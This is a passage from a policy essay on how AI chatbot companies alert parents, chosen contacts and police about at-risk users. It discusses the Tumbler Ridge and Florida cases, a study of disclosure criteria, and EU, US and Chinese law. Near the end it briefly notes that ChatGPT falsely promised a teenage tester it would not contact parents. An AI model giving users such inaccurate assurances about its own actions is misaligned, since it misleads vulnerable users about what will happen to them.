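One of the Institute's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father. No alert arrived in that test, so it doesn't show what OpenAI's reviewers would have done. The case is still serious because her father could learn from an alert that she has been talking about the abuse, or at least have a reason to demand an explanation.

OpenAI does not describe an exception to parental alerts for unsafe homes, and a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. She can refuse to link, but a controlling parent may not accept a refusal. She can also unlink later, but OpenAI notifies the parent when she does. Although that notice makes sense for a worried parent, it could be dangerous if the parent is violent. Meta does not describe an exception either, and because it prefers to alert parents in ambiguous cases, more teenagers could be put at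 risk by an alert.

Human review can catch some of these cases. A reviewer who reads that a father is violent has a strong reason not to alert him, but at present the only alternative appears to be telling no one in the family. The companies could let teenagers name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a grandparent, and send that person the alert when a parent appears to be the danger. This would not work for every teenager, and a relative who lives far away may be slower to help than a parent in the next room.

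Warning the teenager before sending the alert would also help. She could correct a misunderstanding, explain that home is unsafe, or go somewhere safer. But the warning might frighten her or end the conversation, so reviewers would need to be able to skip it when delay looked more dangerous. Neither company has explained why adults should get this warning but teenagers should not.

### Whether earlier consent can justify an alert

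The psychiatric advance directive is a long-standing version of this arrangement. A person who is well records which treatments they would accept or refuse in a later crisis, and often who should speak for them. The directive generally takes effect when they can no longer make treatment decisions themselves. Some people use one to ask clinicians to override objections they expect to make when ill.

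Trusted Contact also lets people decide while calm, and there is some demand for that. Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. However, she described someone they could reach out to themselves, so her account doesn't show that they want a company to message that person.

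The comparison also shows a weakness in the consent. A clinician normally assesses whether a patient has lost the capacity to decide before relying on a directive. OpenAI's reviewers assess whether a conversation suggests serious danger, and a person can be in serious danger of suicide while still able to make decisions. If Ruth replies that she does not want her sister to know, OpenAI can't assume that her earlier choice reflects her real wishes and her objection tonight does not. OpenAI also does not explain whether objecting, or withdrawing from the feature at that point, would stop the alert.

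Even so, the earlier consent can justify a good deal because the alert is so limited. Ruth picked the recipient, her sister agreed to the role, and the message contains no transcript and leads to a check-in, not forced treatment. Under those conditions, the chance that someone calls in time seems worth the risk of one unwanted message. The case is weaker if Ruth signed up at ChatGPT's suggestion during an earlier crisis, or if she and her sister have since fallen out. Asking Ruth each year whether she still wants the same contact would address the second problem with little effort.

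Consent is a much weaker justification for alerting a parent than for alerting a chosen contact. A teenager may link accounts because a parent insists, and she doesn't choose the recipient the way Ruth does. The better justification is that parents are responsible for protecting their children, which gives a company reason to alert them even when a teenager would object. But that reason doesn't apply when the parent is the danger, and it doesn't entitle the company to let the teenager believe that nobody will find out.

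## Reports from AI companies to the police

A report to the police can lead to an arrest and a criminal charge, whereas an alert to a parent usually leads to a conversation at home. A company makes a proactive referral when it reports a user's conversation to the authorities without being asked. In one recent case, OpenAI did not report a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada. In another, Anthropic reported a woman in Florida who reportedly said she used AI like a diary.

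### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged a young Canadian's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The company banned the account and told nobody else.

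On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school and died by suicide, the German broadcaster DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

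OpenAI published its main public explanation of police referrals in August 2025, two months after it banned the attacker's account, so she could not have consulted it before the ban. Even if she had, she would not have known where the threshold lay, because the phrase it used, "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", leaves room for the kind of disagreement OpenAI's staff had over her account. Although its reviewers were worried about her, OpenAI alerted no one except the attacker herself. She could tell from the ban that OpenAI had found a breach of its rules, but not that anyone had considered calling the police.

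### The messages Anthropic reported

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Based on the arrest report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's monitoring detected the messages, and that a human team reviewed them because they were so severe and then contacted the police.

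Deputies detained her at home without incident. According to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026), court records list a felony charge, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The court set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary".

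Anthropic's users can learn in advance that a report to the police is possible. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the relevant clauses. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic can share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". In its terms of service, the company reserves the right to report what users write "at our sole discretion".

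She would have had more trouble learning what leads to a report. Anthropic mentions in its privacy policy that its systems may flag content, but in the documents Cheon and colleagues examined, it does not explain that a flag can lead to human review and then to a call to the police. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary also has little reason to read its terms of service.

The diary comparison also matters legally, because some laws against threats apply only if the writer sent the threat to another person or another person could see it. Cheon and colleagues note that courts would need to decide whether text written only to an AI qualifies. A clearer notice would help users decide what to write, but it might also make some of them easier to convict, because a prosecutor could argue that the defendant knew staff might read her words.

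### How OpenAI's stated policy changed

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI left itself a good deal of freedom by writing only that it "may" report imminent threats to others and was "currently" not referring self-harm cases. The self-harm statement mattered most to Ruth, although "currently" allowed OpenAI to start referring those cases later.

Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said that the June 2025 review had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could report someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, the company would refer it to the police.

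That assurance is easy to give after the attack. Criteria loose enough to cover the attacker's account will also cover people who write similar things and never hurt anyone, and O'Leary did not estimate how many. The timing is also a problem for disclosure, because OpenAI had started revising its criteria several months before the letter, and for part of that time people were probably using ChatGPT under looser criteria than the ones it had published.

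OpenAI's April 2026 notice on community safety told ordinary users about the new criteria. OpenAI also dropped the word "may", writing that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Before notifying the police, it investigates the most serious cases using "structured criteria", which it did not publish. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI did not mention telling them about a police report, so they might not know there is one to contest.

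As of mid-October 2026, that notice was still OpenAI's most specific account of when it contacts the police. Its US privacy policy, updated in September, is much broader. For example, it allows the company to share personal data with governments to protect its own property or when it decides that a user has broken its terms. OpenAI does not say which document takes precedence.

The April notice doesn't repeat the statement about self-harm either. Cheon and colleagues treat the statement as still in effect because OpenAI has not withdrawn it, and Ruth can reasonably do the same. But the statement is in a year-old blog post, which is a poor place for such an important promise.

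### What the law requires

The Government of Canada (2026) introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) in June 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the first version would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The service would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human was available at that moment. DLA Piper says this duty is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

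DLA Piper reads the bill as favouring publication over a duty to report. Companies would have to publish safety plans that include risk assessments, the measures they take and moderation statistics. They would also have to be transparent about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations", according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. How much this helps users will depend on how much detail regulators demand. "Imminent and credible risk" is already a published threshold, but users can learn very little from it about which conversations would meet it.

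Critics expect the bill to increase police reports anyway. An Epoch Times opinion article on its AI provisions argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them. The worry is plausible even without a duty to report, since a company risks much more by missing an attack than by making an unnecessary referral. Publishing the number of referrals, and how many the police considered justified, would help show whether this was happening.

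The bill is not yet law. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that a House of Commons committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee. On 5 December, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) described the bill as ready for changes. DLA Piper warned that some provisions could take years to come into effect even if the bill passes quickly.

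In the United States, companies look to the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts what service providers can reveal about the messages they hold. Police generally need a warrant to obtain the content of messages. But the Act allows a provider to disclose information to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

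The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. If Anthropic believed the Florida messages revealed such an emergency, it could have reported them or stayed silent without breaking the Act. Federal law does require companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. For threats of violence, the Act creates no duty to warn or protect like the one some therapists have. Some scholars want to extend that duty to AI companies.

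It is also unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Its emergency rules suit services such as email, where a provider holds messages people send each other, whereas Ruth is writing to the company's own software. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open and use the exception only as a standard for comparison. If the Act does not cover chatbots, its general ban on disclosure does not apply to them, and companies do not need the exception. Ruth's privacy would then depend more on other laws and on what the company has promised her.

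### When a report can be justified

Cheon and colleagues asked when a company can justify a proactive referral and whether companies publish enough for users to judge. They used contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a disclosure violates someone's privacy depends on the expectations under which she shared the information, not simply on whether it was secret. If Ruth tells her doctor that she drinks too much, the doctor can discuss it with a specialist who is treating her, but not with her employer.

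The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it moves, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of these creates a new flow that needs its own justification. In Florida, the woman's messages passed from the chatbot to detection software, then to Anthropic's reviewers and the sheriff's office, and they could end up in court. The purpose changed from answering her, to preventing harm, to punishing her. A good reason to warn the sheriff is therefore not necessarily a good reason to convict her for what she wrote.

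The study starts from the principle that a company should use conversations only to provide replies, unless it can justify another use. This principle is the researchers' moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who gives more weight to preventing attacks could accept the theory and still require less justification from the company.

To decide what a justification should include, Cheon and colleagues compared AI conversations with counselling, online posts and private messages. They arrived at eight criteria, drawing mainly on three sets of US rules that allow someone to break a confidence to prevent harm: federal health privacy rules, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception and California's rules for psychotherapists.

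| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does a person decide, on the facts, using factors the company has published? | Required |
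| 5. Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended |
| 8. Notice | Does the company explain the process in advance, and tell the user after a referral? | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

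A company can't justify a referral that fails a required criterion. If the referral fails a presumptive criterion, the company can justify it only under a narrow exception published beforehand. Meeting a recommended criterion gives users more protection, but a company can justify a referral without it.

The most debatable choice is how to treat imminence. All three sets of rules require it in some form, but Cheon and colleagues worried that a strict requirement would exclude someone who had bought a gun for an attack but not yet chosen a date. Their exception therefore covers concrete preparations, provided a person has confirmed both the intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. It is unclear whether this would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because press reports mention scenarios of gun violence, which could be fantasy, but no preparations.

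Cheon and colleagues would have the company contact no one about angry outbursts or fiction that show no sign of preparation, though it could direct the user to counselling if necessary. If a user threatens both her family and herself, they would have the company assess the two risks separately and send the police only the part that concerns her family.

### What six companies tell users

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues applied these criteria to 27 public documents from six US companies. Three coauthors each made 48 judgments, eight per company, on the first six criteria, advance notice and notice after a referral. They left out the seventh criterion because it concerns the state. All three agreed on 40 judgments (83%) at first and on 41 (85%) after they changed one rule and reconsidered seven judgments. They settled the rest by majority.

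| Company | Main stated grounds for disclosure | States that a person decides | Promises notice of government requests | Promises notice of its own referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk to others, with broader grounds in its privacy policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property | No | Yes | No |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No | Yes | No |
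| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, protection of property and other situations | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, and crimes against the company, its staff or customers | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | Personal safety, rights and property | No | No | No |

The last two columns show that five companies promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data, but none promises to tell them when the company contacts the police on its own initiative. Users arguably need notice more in the second case, because the suspicion began with the company's own software and staff.

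All three evaluators agreed on this finding for every company. They were unanimous for four of the six companies on both severity and advance notice, and for three on the information sent to the police. Because they all worked from the same guidelines, their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but doesn't show that the guidelines were right.

None of the six companies published the specific criteria it uses to decide whether to make a report, and none required that the target be identifiable. Only OpenAI stated that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. The other five did not rule it out, so a user who talks about self-harm with one of their chatbots can't know from these documents whether the company might report them.

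OpenAI's relatively good result depends on which of its documents takes precedence. In the first round, all three evaluators took its broad privacy policy to define when it may make police referrals. They then adopted a rule that a specific notice about referrals, such as the one OpenAI issued in April, overrides a general policy. Under that rule, OpenAI is the only one of the six companies that limits referrals to imminent threats to life or physical safety. If the general policies take precedence, none of the six does. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating in its privacy policy that the April notice is binding on referrals.

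The study covers only public documents, so it can't show what companies do in practice. According to the arrest report, people at Anthropic reviewed the Florida messages before contacting the police, although Anthropic does not state in these documents that a person makes that decision. Some companies may likewise inform users after a referral without having promised to. A few of the Google, Microsoft and Meta documents cover the whole company, so it is not always clear that they apply to that company's chatbot.

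### Telling users afterwards

Telling users immediately that they have been reported to the police can be dangerous, so companies have strong reasons to stay silent while the danger lasts. If Anthropic had told the woman in Florida about its report while deputies were on their way, it would have warned someone who had allegedly just written about a new gun. Other users might attack sooner, destroy evidence or take revenge on someone they had threatened.

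They are weaker reasons for never telling the user. A user whom the police arrest will probably learn about the report, as the woman in Florida did, but people whom the police investigate and quietly rule out may never find out. If the novelist writes a shooting in the first person and a reviewer mistakes it for a plan, the police might close the case after a brief check, but her name and part of her draft could remain in a police file. She is among the least dangerous people in the system, and she has the most to gain from a notice because it would let her correct the mistake.

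Companies already accept some risk of alerting users. OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately when it finds a serious breach, so the user learns that the company has seen something it objects to. Canada's bill would require a chatbot to interrupt anyone who expressed an intention to kill. Users could react more strongly to learning that the police are involved, so these examples don't support notifying them immediately, but they do make it harder to defend keeping a report completely secret once the danger has passed.

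Delayed notice is a reasonable middle course, and companies already use it for government requests. Google promises to inform the user "if we learn that the emergency has passed", and Meta and OpenAI make similar promises in some cases. Cheon and colleagues propose extending the practice to referrals that companies make on their own initiative. A company would tell the user after the risk had ended. If notice would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or break a legal duty of confidentiality, the company could wait longer or stay silent, but it would have to record its reasons.

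The difficulty is deciding when the risk has ended. A company may never hear what the police found, and Google's promise applies only if Google learns that the emergency is over. A default date would help. For example, the company could notify the user after 90 days unless the police or its own reviewers gave a written reason to wait, and it could review that reason at regular intervals. Ninety days is arbitrary, and some people will still be dangerous when it ends. But a default would require someone to justify not telling the user, which can now happen without any decision.

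The notice to the user could be short. It should give the date of the report, the authority that received it, the kind of information the company sent and a way to dispute the company's assessment. It should not name the reviewers or reveal the whereabouts of anyone the user threatened. Even a careful message could upset someone who is still unwell, so it should also include a way to reach support.

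A more limited alternative is to follow US health privacy rules, which let patients ask for a list of certain disclosures of their information. AI companies could let users request a similar list of police referrals, with the same delays. This would help users who suspect they have been reported, but the novelist would have no reason to ask.

Cheon and colleagues recommend notice after a referral but don't require it, because none of the rules they examined requires anyone to give it unasked. That seems too cautious. They require advance notice partly so that users can contest a referral, and the novelist can't contest a report she doesn't know about.

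## What AI and data protection law requires companies to tell users

None of the six companies promises to tell users about referrals it makes on its own initiative, so users must rely on the law for that notice. In the EU, several US states and China, companies must disclose some facts about their chatbots, most often that users are talking to software. Companies have far fewer duties to tell users what the software has inferred about them.

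### The EU's notice of emotion recognition

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers of an emotion recognition system to "inform the natural persons exposed thereto of the operation of the system" (European Commission, *Article 50*). A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops the system or markets it under its own name, and one company can be both. A company that runs a voice assistant for the public and decides whether to analyse users' tone is probably the deployer, but a person who uses the assistant at home is not.

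According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deployers must give the notice clearly, in an accessible form, and no later than a person's first exposure to the system. They must inform children as well as adults, and the duty applies even if the company records a voice and analyses it later. The notice can take different forms, and one of the Commission's examples is a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

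Deployers do not have to explain why they use the system. The Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, repeats this and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voice assistant could therefore comply with one sentence, such as "This service uses your voice to recognise emotions." Ruth would not learn from it whether the company was improving its product or looking for signs of suicide risk, or that the result might reach her sister. The company would not have to tell her anything more when it detected something.

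The Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. The Commission ties this exemption to the legal powers of law enforcement authorities, so a private company that monitors users for violent intent could not easily rely on it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the content of a draft in July 2026. Its page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted. The page, which the Commission last updated on 5 November, lists no changes to the July text.

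### The same words, typed and spoken

Article 50(3) almost certainly does not cover scanning typed messages, which is the main form of safety monitoring in chatbots. An emotion recognition system must work from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. These include a person's face, voice and way of walking, but not their choice of words.

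Suppose that Ruth tells an assistant she is all right, just tired of everything, and that the company wants to know how she feels. Whether she is entitled to a notice depends on what its software analyses:

| How Ruth communicates | What the software analyses | Notice under Article 50(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| She types | The words | No |
| She types | The words and her typing rhythm | Yes |
| She speaks | A transcript of the words | Probably not |
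| She speaks | Pitch, pace and volume | Yes |

The first two answers follow the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026). Under that draft, inferring emotions from how a person types relies on biometric data, while inferring them from the typed text does not. The Commission's example of the latter is software that judges the tone of an article. This differs from detecting distress in a person's messages, but the same reasoning applies to both. The law firm CMS reports the same rule for written text in *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, its summary of earlier guidance on topics including the EU ban on emotion recognition at work.

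The transcript is a less certain case because the company has to process Ruth's voice to produce it, but if the software then draws its conclusion only from the words, the case looks much more like typing. For tone, a close comparison in the Commission's draft is call-centre software that uses customers' pitch and volume to judge whether they are angry, which the draft counts as an emotion recognition system. Noticing that a voice is raised does not count unless the system uses this to infer an emotion or intention.

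Companies could still dispute the last row in two ways. First, the definition covers systems whose purpose is to infer emotions or intentions, and a voice model may respond gently to a trembling voice even though nobody designed it to detect distress. The Commission's draft leaves this to be decided case by case, noting that companions with voice or video calls might be intended for emotion recognition. Second, a company could argue that its software detects depression, which is an illness rather than an emotion. The definition does exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the draft adds that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. But this argument is weak if the software infers sadness in order to detect depression. The Commission rejects a similar attempt to avoid the rules by calling emotions "attitudes".

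Treating biometric data more strictly than text is reasonable, because people choose their words but have little control over what their voices reveal, and because the Commission has serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. But the distinction has little to do with how a company acts on what it detects. Article 50(3) requires companies to tell users about a voice system that detects emotion only to soften its replies, but not about a system that scans typed messages and can prompt human review and a call to the police.

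Emotion recognition systems also count as high-risk under the Act, which brings further duties from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Article 86 will then let people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This could serve as notice after the fact for someone whose voice led to a police report, but only if she knew enough to ask.

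### When a risk flag is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to typed text as well as speech. It gives special protection to health data, meaning personal data that reveal information about someone's physical or mental health. A safety summary that records that Ruth has had suicidal thoughts this week clearly contains health data. A company generally needs an exception, such as explicit consent, to process such data. Ruth's consent is valid only if the company tells her what she is agreeing to.

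A bare flag is harder to classify, though the Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In 2022 it held that data can be sensitive even when they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the protection does not depend on whether the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although some customers might have been buying for someone else. After these rulings, a company would struggle to argue that its flags are not health data just because most of them are wrong.

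None of these rulings concerned a chatbot, though, and a company could argue that its flag describes a text's topic, not the writer's health. This fairly describes a classifier like Anthropic's, which also flags fiction. The argument weakens once the company uses the flag to decide what to do about the user. A reviewer who asks whether Ruth is in danger is assessing Ruth, even if the classifier was built to label topics.

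### What the GDPR requires in advance

Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from a user, as a chatbot does when Ruth types. When it collects the data, the company must tell her its purposes and legal basis, who may receive the data, her rights, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide how long. This is mostly standing notice, which a privacy policy can provide. A policy that mentions only "improving and protecting our services" would be a poor way to disclose a search for suicide risk. OpenAI's statement that it keeps safety summaries for a "limited time" would not, on its own, meet the retention requirement.

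Article 14 covers data that a company did not collect from the person. In a 2024 case about Covid certificates, the Court of Justice applied the article to data that an authority had generated itself. A risk score generated from Ruth's messages is arguably data of that kind. If so, the company must tell Ruth what categories of data it has created, normally within a month and, if it plans to share the data with someone else, no later than when it first does so.

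This argument is not settled law. The case concerned certificates issued by a public body, whereas a chatbot's score comes directly from what the user wrote. Even if the argument succeeds, Article 14 requires the company to disclose the category of data ("assessments of self-harm risk"), not Ruth's result. The company also does not have to repeat information she already has, so a clear line in its privacy policy might be enough.

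Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It expressly includes profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health or behaviour. A classifier that scores Ruth's risk of harming herself appears to count as profiling. Where such a decision is allowed, the company must usually let her obtain human review, give her view and contest the result. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

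Most safety monitoring probably falls outside these rules. A helpline banner or a change of model is unlikely to have a significant enough effect, and companies generally say that people review a case before they alert a relative or the police. But human review does not always exempt a company. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. The same argument could be made against a company whose reviewers approved nearly every flag. Without figures on how often OpenAI's reviewers dismiss cases, outsiders can't judge how much the monitoring system's score determines the outcome.

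When the duty to explain applies, the company does not have to publish its classifier. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, and that a complex formula would not achieve this. Telling Ruth "we consider explicit statements about suicide and related messages from the past month" would be more useful to her than giving her a threshold of 0.83, and it would be less help to someone trying to avoid detection.

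### Whether Ruth could obtain her risk flag

Article 15 gives people a right to see their personal data, which is Ruth's best chance of finding out what a company has concluded about her. The company must provide a copy and normally has one month to reply. The Court of Justice held in a 2017 case about an examiner's comments that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. European data protection authorities also say that people can see the profile a company has made of them and the categories it has put them in. Ruth should therefore be able to see a stored flag linked to her account or a safety summary about her.

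Several things could prevent her from getting it. If the company scored her message with the classifier but kept nothing, it has nothing to give her. It can also withhold material if disclosing it would harm the rights of others, for example by identifying someone who reported her. National law can add further limits. Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European company, restricts access to health data when seeing it would be likely to cause serious harm to the person's physical or mental health. A company might invoke this rule for someone in crisis, but it would need a reason specific to that person, and the rule would be hard to use against the novelist.

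The right also covers disclosures to other people. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person can usually demand the names of the actual recipients of her data, not just their type. Ruth could use this right to find out whether OpenAI had written to her sister. It is less clear whether the novelist could learn about a police report. The GDPR does not treat authorities as recipients when they receive data for a particular inquiry, but a proactive referral may arrive before any inquiry exists. National rules that protect investigations could also delay the answer.

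No court appears to have ordered a chatbot company to hand over a suicide-risk flag, so the strength of this right in practice is unknown.

### Four American chatbot laws

Several US states regulate chatbots that simulate companionship. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's companion law came first, in November 2025. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets the California, Washington and Oregon laws side by side. The table adds New York's law as enacted:

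| Duty | California | New York | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "this is AI" | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it human |
| Refer users to crisis services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with further help if the user still expresses risk |
| Publish the protocol | Yes | No | Yes, on the website and in the app | Yes |
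| Report totals | To the state each year, from July 2027 | No | Publish the past year's referrals | Publish an annual report |
| Tell a user that the system inferred a risk | No | No | No | No |

California and Washington define companion chatbots by what they can do. Gluck thinks these definitions may cover general assistants even if companionship is not their main purpose. Oregon's definition is narrower because it requires the system to remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain personal conversations. It also refers to software that can "recognize emotion from input", without requiring biometric data. This wording therefore includes emotion in ordinary text, which the EU's notice requirement leaves out, but it determines which products the law covers, not what companies must tell users.

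The crisis referral comes closest to revealing an inference. If Ruth writes that she wants to die and a helpline number appears, she can guess that the system reacted to her message. But a company can comply by showing the number, without mentioning a classifier, a stored flag or human review. SB 243 also ties the referral to a user who "expresses" suicidal thoughts. If software instead infers a risk from a week of small remarks, it is doubtful that Ruth has expressed such thoughts, so she is less likely to get a referral, even though she is also less likely to expect that inference.

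Oregon's law may go somewhat further, because operators must detect intent as well as suicidal thoughts. They must also use clinical expertise to decide what to do when someone continues to express a risk after receiving a referral. Gluck points out that the law does not define this "additional intervention", so whether it could include contacting someone is unclear. Companies will have to publish the details of their protocols whatever they decide.

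The usefulness of these protocols will depend on how much detail companies provide. Washington requires companies to disclose the safeguards they use to detect suicidal expressions, which should tell users roughly what the software looks for. None of the laws, as Gluck summarises them, expressly requires a company to say whether staff may read a flagged conversation or when it contacts the police.

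The totals that companies must report in California, Washington and Oregon count referrals to crisis services. A company that showed a helpline to every flagged user would include all its false positives, and nobody could tell from the total how many there were. The company would not have to report how many conversations staff read or how many led to an alert. Companies could publish these figures without identifying anyone, and users would learn far more from them about what happens after a flag.

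Oregon will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from materially misrepresenting its capabilities to users they know or have reason to believe are minors, including when the minor asks directly. This might help prevent false assurances like ChatGPT's promise to a tester that it would not contact parents. A court might decide that alerts sent by OpenAI are not a "capability" of the chatbot, or that ChatGPT is not a companion under Oregon's narrow definition. Still, the rule addresses what the chatbot tells a worried teenager, which a published protocol can't correct.

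General privacy laws may give users more information than the chatbot laws do. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that people can ask businesses covered by the state's privacy act for the inferences those businesses have drawn about them. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, and it lets people request a list of the third parties that received it. Under both laws, as under the GDPR, users have to request this information, and a company does not have to tell Ruth about a flag when it creates one.

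### China's duty to intervene

China has gone further than the EU or these states in requiring companies to act. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover products that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or tools that answer factual questions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), when a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming content and encourage her to seek help. When it detects a threat to life, such as an intention to attempt suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. The firm also lists major property loss as a trigger for contact.

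The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 was more specific. It would have required a person to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user explicitly said they were going to attempt suicide or harm themselves. Latham & Watkins lists intervention and contact among the final duties, but not human takeover. Without that requirement, a company can let the software continue the conversation, which is cheaper and allows a faster reply. But the user may lose the clearest sign that their situation has changed, since they would probably notice a human taking over, especially if that person introduced themselves.

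The draft would have required providers to collect emergency contact details from minors and older people at registration. In the final measures, according to Latham & Watkins, providers must enter into service agreements under which users supply necessary information, including their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The firm does not describe this requirement as limited to particular age groups. Asking for these details hints at how they might be used, but users may not realise that software will decide when to use them.

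Chinese rules require providers to tell users that they are interacting with AI, remind them of this when they show signs of dependence, and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The rules also make it compulsory to contact someone about a user in some cases, but Latham & Watkins's account of them lists no duty to warn her beforehand or tell her afterwards. On this account, she also gets no chance to explain that her message was fiction or that her guardian is dangerous. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which adults choose to switch on, does warn users before contacting someone.

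China's general privacy law may require part of the missing notice. Companies must normally explain in advance how they will use personal information. If an emergency that threatens life, health or property prevents timely notice, they must inform the person promptly once it has passed. A user whose provider contacted her brother could argue that this entitles her to an explanation. The provider could reply that its service agreement had already given her the information, in which case the rule would require no further notice. Even so, the law shows that a legislature can require notice after an emergency without requiring a company to warn someone during it.

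### What remains undisclosed

The table below compares the laws by what a user would learn. It leaves out the "this is AI" notice, which the EU, all four states and China require in some form.

| What the user could learn | EU AI Act, Article 50(3) | GDPR | Four US chatbot laws | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That monitoring exists | Yes, if it uses biometric data | Yes, through the stated purposes | Through the protocol, except in New York | Indirectly, from the request for a contact |
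| What it can lead to | No | Possible recipients; more for significant automated decisions | Mainly referral to a helpline | Indirectly, from the same request |
| What triggers it | No | The general logic, for significant automated decisions | In general terms, where the protocol is public | No duty listed |
| What the system inferred about her | No | On request, if the company stored it | No | No duty listed |
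| What action the company took | No | Recipients, on request and with exceptions | Only the referral she sees | No duty listed, though privacy law may require later notice |

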